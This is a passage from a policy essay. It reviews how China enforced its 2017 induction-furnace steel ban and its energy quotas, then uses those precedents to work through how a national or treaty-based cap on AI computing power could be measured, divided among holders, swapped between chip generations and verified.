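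Kallanish's *MIIT* (2018) reported that MIIT went further and said China had probably made less steel in 2017 than in 2016 once hidden steel was included. Recorded output rose from 808 to 832 million tonnes, so this was true if hidden output fell by more than 24 million tonnes. Marcus and Villa's estimates imply a fall of 40 million. Lu's imply a fall of perhaps half of 25 million, since the furnaces could still run until June, so total output would have risen. Statisticians later added 39 million tonnes to the 2017 figure, which makes the recorded rise 63 million, more than even Marcus and Villa's estimate of the furnaces' entire 2016 output. MIIT's claim would then hold only if the recorded figure for 2016 was also far too low.

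### Restarts and later inspections

By November 2017 Liaoning had already been checking tip-offs about induction-furnace steel, which was one reason for Fushun's new routine. National inspectors returned in May and June 2018 to look for mills that had restarted production, and they inspected Guizhou and Yunnan in September 2019. According to a Chinese government report, an MIIT official acknowledged in January 2020 that some mills had gone back to making the steel when prices recovered. He did not say how many mills had done so or how many tonnes they had made.

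The exemption for stainless steel lasted longer than the government wanted. In 2020 the NDRC set a deadline of 31 December, three and a half years after the main deadline, for stopping mills from improperly using induction furnaces to make stainless and tool steel.

Inspectors also turned to legal companies. In December 2018, MIIT decided to remove 11 steel firms from its list of qualified producers for breaking environmental and safety rules, which effectively shut them down, and threatened 17 more, according to Caixin Global's *Government Effectively Shuts Down Rule-Breaking Steelmakers* (2018). When it ordered the November 2019 count of steel plants, the government disclosed that some were producing more than 150% of their recorded capacity. Fastmarkets' *Why China's new 2024 steel output cut policy is altering value chain* (2024) reported another official notice calling for a crackdown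 on illegal capacity.

### Did the campaign outlast the attention?

The obvious weakness of campaigns is that offenders come back once officials report success and move on to another problem. China's earlier policies against induction furnaces support this view, since they dated from 2002 and achieved little. The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity (2017), a group of 33 economies that included China, found more generally that administrative measures to close steel capacity can bring immediate results, but that the results last only if governments also deal with the causes of the excess.

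The 2017 closures nevertheless seem to have largely held. In January 2020 the official total was still "more than 140 million tons", so two more years of inspections, satellite images and tip-offs had apparently not uncovered much more illegal capacity. Recorded mills were also running at full capacity in 2019, which suggests that not many customers had gone back to illegal suppliers. This evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from the agencies that ran the campaign. But the closures could have failed only if hundreds of mills had restarted without the grid companies or their legal competitors reporting them.

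Continued attention partly explains why the closure lasted, so the sceptics are partly right. The government kept inspecting for at least three years and made some of the campaign routine, as with Fushun's monthly power reports. Other conditions also made this closure easier to maintain than an energy target.

Legal steelmakers had a lot to gain from the crackdown. By late February 2017 the price of reinforcing bar in Beijing had risen 32% since the start of the year, while the price of hot-rolled coil, a flat product that induction-furnace mills mostly didn't make, had risen only 4%. Traders' expectations and other costs also played a part, but the difference between the two products suggests that the crackdown mattered. Members of the steel association made a profit of 23.28 billion yuan in the first quarter, after a loss of 8.63 billion a year earlier, according to SMM (2017). The association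 helped write the list of permitted uses and hosted the national platform for tip-offs. Few people had such a direct interest in reporting a province that missed its energy target.

The high prices that made legal mills profitable also tempted illegal mills to reopen, which could have undermined the closure. The closed furnaces left a surplus of scrap, which should have made scrap cheap and illegal melting more profitable. But legal mills had spare capacity and used little scrap per tonne of steel, so they could absorb the surplus, and a 40% export duty kept most of it in China. An illegal mill now had to compete with large legal ones for scrap, which went some way towards removing the cause of illegal production, as the Global Forum recommended.

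The rule was also simple to enforce. Officials didn't have to calculate how much induction-furnace steel each province could make, because all of it was banned outside the permitted uses. After 30 June 2017, any induction furnace melting scrap for construction steel was illegal, and the local officials responsible knew that Beijing had punished others for the same thing. Energy inspectors in Shanxi had found dozens of unapproved projects that might still be approved later, but an illegal furnace could not be, and the 2018 capacity-swap rules barred its owner from exchanging it for the right to build a legal one.

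Companies kept evading the limits, but they shifted to methods that less clearly broke the rules. Under a ban on net capacity additions, a company could still build a steel plant and call it a ferroalloy project, or run a registered furnace far above its rated capacity. Inspectors could find these cases only by checking what a plant made and how much, which takes much longer than checking whether a furnace exists.

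## Applying these methods to a compute allowance

No country seems to cap its total AI computing, so no government has yet had to divide a compute allowance. Export controls restrict which chips some countries can buy, but they don't give a government a total to share out. China has a growth target instead of a cap. MIIT wants the country to have 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. The target is nearly four times the 2,592 EFLOPS China had at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

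The United States is no closer to a cap. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a proposal to slow development of the most advanced AI, saying America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who made the proposal concedes that a verifiable limit on both countries may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

Researchers have drafted several compute limits, borrowing mostly from nuclear treaties and pollution trading. None of the drafts seems to be modeled on China's energy or steel quotas.

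### Proposals for limiting compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training any AI model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that researchers often use as a unit for comparing computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would take about two years to reach 10^24 calculations. That limit applies to each training run separately, so one company's training doesn't reduce how much another may do, and there is no total to divide.

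The scenario in *AI 2040: Plan A* would require dividing a compute allowance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, countries agree to limit the growth of their compute production to fourfold a year, and the American cap reaches 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, according to passages quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Governments in the scenario run the cap through tradable permits and use the proceeds to pay for a citizens' dividend. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance.

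*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes yearly allowances for the calculations companies use to serve finished models to consumers. It leaves training out because a limit there would harm research, whereas Scher and colleagues would restrict training and try to preserve the use of existing models. The first proposal is mainly about efficiency and the second about superintelligence, but both require inspectors to be able to tell what a chip is being used for.

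AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for the United States alone, divides each company's computing by use. In one version, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, which leaves 5% for making its models more capable. Like China's energy intensity targets, these are ratios and don't limit the total. A company that doubles its chips also doubles the computing it can use to make its models more capable.

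All these proposals need better tools than inspectors have today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that isn't yet reliable enough.

### What an allowance could count

Counting chips is simple but treats a new chip the same as one several times slower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore weights each chip by the peak number of calculations it can do per second with 8-bit numbers, divided by the H100's figure.

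The number format matters because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers and about half as many with 16-bit ones. China's official stock at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That equals about 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit calculations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. A treaty that didn't specify the format could therefore be off by a factor of two. Another measure, total processing performance, mostly avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists total processing performance among the units an agreement could use, and says the agreement would also have to specify which types of chip it covers.

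Peak speed is still a poor measure of what some chips can do. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic but high memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can fetch data. It counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by peak speed, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. A company that retires 10,000 H100s at a swap ratio of 1.25:1 may install 8,000 H100-equivalents, which could be about 53,000 H20s. Its counted capacity would fall by 20%, but it could serve perhaps five times as many users. A regulator could close this loophole by rating each chip on both arithmetic and bandwidth and counting the higher rating.

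**Electrical power** is easier to check because the grid company already meters it. The world's AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a data centre that reports 1,000 H100-equivalents but draws 10 megawatts is using about 15 times the expected power and would need to explain the difference.

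If the allowance itself were set in power, though, it would loosen every year. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Each megawatt therefore did about a third more computing every year. If that continued for five years and companies kept replacing their chips, computing could grow more than fourfold under a fixed power cap. Shanghai's energy quotas for data centres have the same problem.

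An allowance could instead limit **computation used**, measured in calculations or chip-hours over a year. This is closest to what some proposals want to control, but like any limit on a flow, it requires continuous records. It also differs a lot from a limit on chips, because use can rise without new chips. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026) reports that Chinese computing facilities were 71.4% utilised in mid-2026. If China froze its stock of chips at that point, use could still rise by up to 40%.

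Shanghai has started to measure computing by tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies charge for, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026). Tokens are useful for billing but would be a poor unit for a quota, because a large model does far more calculations per token than a small one. A company could stay within a token limit while using much more computing by running larger models.

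Chips weighted by performance are the best of these units for limiting what a country holds, and metered power can be used to check the count. Counting chips is not enough to prevent particular uses, because the same chips can usually train a model or run one.

### How much computing China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated China's total computing by adding up every way of getting chips:

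| Source of AI computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

A second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates have wide error margins.

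ChinaTalk's figure is about a seventh of the world's total, while Epoch AI says that Chinese companies own just over 5%. They differ mostly because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, rented computing and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Removing these from ChinaTalk's estimate leaves about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or a little under 6% of the world's 20 million. In treaty talks, China's negotiators would presumably prefer whichever definition gave the country more room.

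The official figure is also fairly close to the table's total for chips inside China. The table's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the government's end-2025 figure implies 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit calculations. The closeness may partly be luck, because officials are unlikely to have a full count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

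Much less is known about who holds these chips. Epoch AI puts all Chinese owners in one category. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, reported 92.5 EFLOPS of computing capacity in its 2025 results, according to TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025*. If it measures capacity the way the government does, it had just under 6% of the national total. Xinhua reports that 52 sites each have more than 10,000 AI chips, but it doesn't say who owns them.

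Local governments own some of the rest. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, found large differences in how heavily AI computing centres were used. It said that centres built by local governments and state investment companies, in particular, could deliver more value. If China divided an allowance according to existing holdings, it would reward those governments for building little-used centres.

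### Dividing 200,000 units among three holders

In this invented example, a country has AI chips worth 1,000,000 performance units, each equal to one H100. Its compute allowance lets this stock grow by 200,000 units, and the government keeps 20,000 of them in reserve, as Jiangsu did with part of its energy quota. That leaves 180,000 to divide among three holders: a cloud company that already has 500,000 units, an AI laboratory that has 200,000 and public research institutes that have 300,000.

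Under equal growth, every holder gets 18% of what it already has.

The government could also base the shares on results, as the NDRC did when it promised larger energy quotas to provinces with a high GDP per unit of energy. Suppose the cloud company earns $5,000 a year per unit, the laboratory $4,000 and the research institutes $1,000, mostly from contracts. The government would then divide the 180,000 units in proportion to their total revenues of $2.5 billion, $0.8 billion and $0.3 billion.

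To divide by need, officials ask each holder to document how many more units it requires. They accept 100,000 for the cloud company and 150,000 for each of the others. The total is 400,000, so each holder gets 45% of its accepted need.

| Holder | Units now | Equal growth | By results | By need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 500,000 | 90,000 | 125,000 | 45,000 |
| Laboratory | 200,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 | 67,500 |
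| Public research | 300,000 | 54,000 | 15,000 | 67,500 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **180,000** | **180,000** | **180,000** |

The laboratory would object to equal growth because it could never catch up with the cloud company, however good its work. A start-up would object more strongly because, starting from zero, it would gain nothing from 18% growth and would have to rely on the reserve.

Public researchers would object to dividing the allowance by results. They may make valuable discoveries but don't sell them, and their allowance would grow by only 5% while the cloud company's grew by 25%. The laboratory might object too, because a model it is training now won't earn anything until next year.

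The cloud company would object to dividing the allowance by need, because it would get half as much as under equal growth and can't easily document what its customers will want. It could also point out that need is easy to exaggerate. If the laboratory convinced officials that it needed 300,000 units instead of 150,000, its share would rise from 67,500 to about 98,000, and the increase would come out of the other two's shares. China's provinces bargained over their energy targets for the same reason.

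Equal growth leaves the least room for exaggeration, provided the government bases it on holdings at a past date. But it gives the most to companies that are already large. If a permit for one unit sold for $10,000, the cloud company's 90,000 free units would be worth $900 million. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all human work, owners of computing hardware and robots will take a growing share of national income. If they are right, giving permits away would become more unfair every year. An auction would let the public share the gain, though the research institutes would need a grant to bid against the other two.

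Under any division, the government also has to decide whether an allowance belongs to a chip's owner or its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Suppose the laboratory in the example also rents 100,000 of the cloud company's 500,000 units. If both count them, the national stock appears to be 1,100,000. If only the owner counts them, the laboratory depends on a cloud company that may be a competitor. Giving the allowance to users better fits the aim of sharing out computing, but owners are easier to inspect. The government could license the owner's chips and require monthly reports of who used them.

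Dividing an allowance into small shares can also leave no recipient with enough to train a large model. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, while much smaller centres are enough for adapting small models or running finished ones. If 30 universities split the 54,000 units that public research gets under equal growth, each would have 1,800. They could all do useful work, but none could train a large model with its new units. A shared national cluster would suit them better, though a committee would have to decide who uses it.

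The same argument arises between countries. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, as equal growth would. The review of Plan A describes the reverse dispute over robots, where China is ahead and the United States would object to a cap based on current numbers. A negotiator would find it hard to defend existing holdings as the fair basis for dividing compute while rejecting them for robots.

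### Swapping old chips for new ones

Suppose a company wants to replace 12,500 old chips, each worth one performance unit, with new ones that are three times as fast and use twice as much electricity. The government applies a swap ratio of 1.25:1, as China did for steel. How many new chips the company gets depends on what the ratio applies to:

| What the rule counts | New chips allowed | Computing capacity afterwards (units) | Change |
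|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.4 times as much |
| Electrical power | 5,000 | 15,000 | +20% |
| Performance | 3,333 | 10,000 | −20% |

If the rule counts chips, the company ends up with a fifth fewer chips but 2.4 times the capacity. In general, when a new chip is s times as fast as an old one and the swap ratio is r, capacity changes by a factor of

s ÷ r

To keep capacity from growing, the ratio here would have to be at least 3:1. If the next generation were twice as fast, it would have to be 6:1. MIIT could keep its steel ratios unchanged for several years because a new furnace makes only a little more per unit of size than the figure in the table.

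Counting performance solves this, but a ratio above 1:1 then discourages upgrades. The company in the example loses a fifth of its computing and cuts its electricity use by 47%. If it earns more from computing than it spends on power, it will keep the old chips. China used high ratios because it wanted to reduce steel capacity. Where the allowance already limits total computing, a 1:1 swap by performance is enough.

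Performance ratings don't solve the problem of idle capacity. If the 12,500 old chips were sitting unused in a warehouse, replacing them with 10,000 units of new chips that were running would increase the amount of computing done. The regulator would also need proof that the owner had destroyed the old chips, because chips are much easier to ship abroad than a dismantled furnace.

### Where computing differs from energy and steel

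The comparison is weakest for a division among regions. TelecomLead reports that China Mobile's network can carry data to its computing centres anywhere in the country in about 20 milliseconds. A company in Shanghai can therefore use chips in Guizhou for most purposes, and would rent them there if Shanghai had a small share of the allowance and Guizhou a large one. The division would determine where data centres and their tax revenue went, but have little effect on who could use AI. By contrast, a province with a tight energy cap couldn't run its own smelters on another province's quota in this way.

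Companies can also rent computing in other countries. More than a third of the computing in ChinaTalk's estimate is in foreign data centres, so a limit that covered only chips inside China would miss that share and encourage companies to rent more abroad. ChinaTalk thinks network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training, but this seems doubtful. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second between the data centre and its customer hardly matters. A compute allowance would have to count what a country's companies rent abroad, or every country with many data centres would have to join the treaty.

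Exempting small users is also riskier with compute than with energy. China's energy scheme could ignore small workshops because even a thousand of them together couldn't do the work of a steelworks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may let people combine small computing clusters for one large training run.

AI computing capacity also grows much faster than energy use. The provincial energy quotas of 2016 allowed growth of about 15% over five years. China's official stock of AI computing grew by 19% between June and September 2026 alone, and by 146% in a year. At that growth rate, if a government divided a compute allowance almost a year late, as the State Council did with the energy quotas, the baseline would be less than half of what companies had. A compute allowance would need yearly or even quarterly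 quotas, with the rules settled in advance so that officials only had to fill in the numbers.

Better algorithms could let a country's AI keep improving even if the country stayed within its compute allowance every year. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same number of calculations become more capable over time, so they want to restrict some research as well as chips. Steel has no comparable problem, since a tonne of reinforcing bar holds up about as much building as it did ten years ago.

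Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could inspect five companies far more thoroughly than China inspected its 16,000 large energy users. But with so few recipients, any formula for dividing the allowance would in effect decide how much each particular company gets, and each can afford to lobby over every term. Trading would also work badly, because a company with spare permits might prefer to leave them unused rather than sell them to one of its four main rivals, much as provinces had reason to hold on to spare energy quota.

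The value of what AI produces is harder to measure than tonnes of steel. GDP was an imperfect measure of what energy produced, but every province at least reported it. A chip might be used in the morning to help customers write emails and in the afternoon for medical research that pays off in ten years. A measure based on revenue would give the emails more weight. AI Futures Project has a clever way to avoid part of this problem for safety research. Auditors mainly check that the company has published the research, so they don't have to judge its value. A company that used computing meant for safety research to do commercial research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

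China could also loosen its energy caps when they became inconvenient, as it did by exempting renewable power and feedstock. A government bound by a treaty couldn't loosen its compute cap on its own. If it gave an extra 50,000 units to a hospital network, it would have to take them from a reserve or from someone else. That makes a reserve more important than it was in China, and a reserve of 20,000 units out of 200,000 may be too small. Treaties can allow some flexibility, and Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds later, but a laboratory that runs short in March can't wait for the United States and China to negotiate a change.

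### Do the precedents mislead?

The best reason to distrust the Chinese precedents is that China could miss its quotas slightly without much harm. In 2016 the provincial energy caps added up to 3% more than the national cap, and the worst likely result was some extra coal smoke. If 3% of the computing power inside China escaped a compute limit, that would be about 54,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their top speed, they could do 10^24 calculations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in any training run, in a little over five hours. If the limit is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, 97% compliance could be a complete failure, and China's practice of tolerating rough figures and correcting them later would be the wrong one to copy.

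A stronger form of the objection is that China's officials mostly wanted to meet the energy targets without slowing growth, and relaxed the rules whenever the two conflicted. Their record therefore shows how a government manages a soft limit that it controls, and is a much weaker guide to managing a hard limit that a foreign rival is watching.

The first reply is that this argument is mainly about verification, and dividing an allowance is a separate job. Even with perfect inspection, someone has to decide how many chips a university gets. Holders will still ask for more than they need, give up their worst equipment first and look for exempt categories. Provinces, steelmakers and coal mines all did some version of this, for reasons that had little to do with coal or steel. They had a valuable quota and knew more than the officials handing it out, and the same would be true of AI companies.

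A second reply is that computing should be easier to count. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues that large AI clusters are easy to detect, their performance is measurable, and very few suppliers can make the chips. China lacked these advantages with induction furnaces, which small workshops could build and rebuild. If every chip had a record from the factory onwards, a government could start from a far better baseline than Jiangsu had for its cities.

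So far the evidence for this second reply is mixed. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so sellers and governments have already lost track of many chips. But trade records reveal some of the smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI takes the gap as a sign of smuggling, and investigators could combine it with power data to look for the missing chips.

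The first reply is stronger. China's experience is useful for predicting how companies and regions would behave under compute quotas, because the incentives are so similar. It is a poor guide to how much cheating there could be before a compute limit stopped working. A limit meant to slow the whole industry's growth could probably tolerate errors of a few per cent, as the energy caps did, but one meant to prevent even one dangerous training run could not, and would need much stricter inspection than China ever applied to energy or steel.
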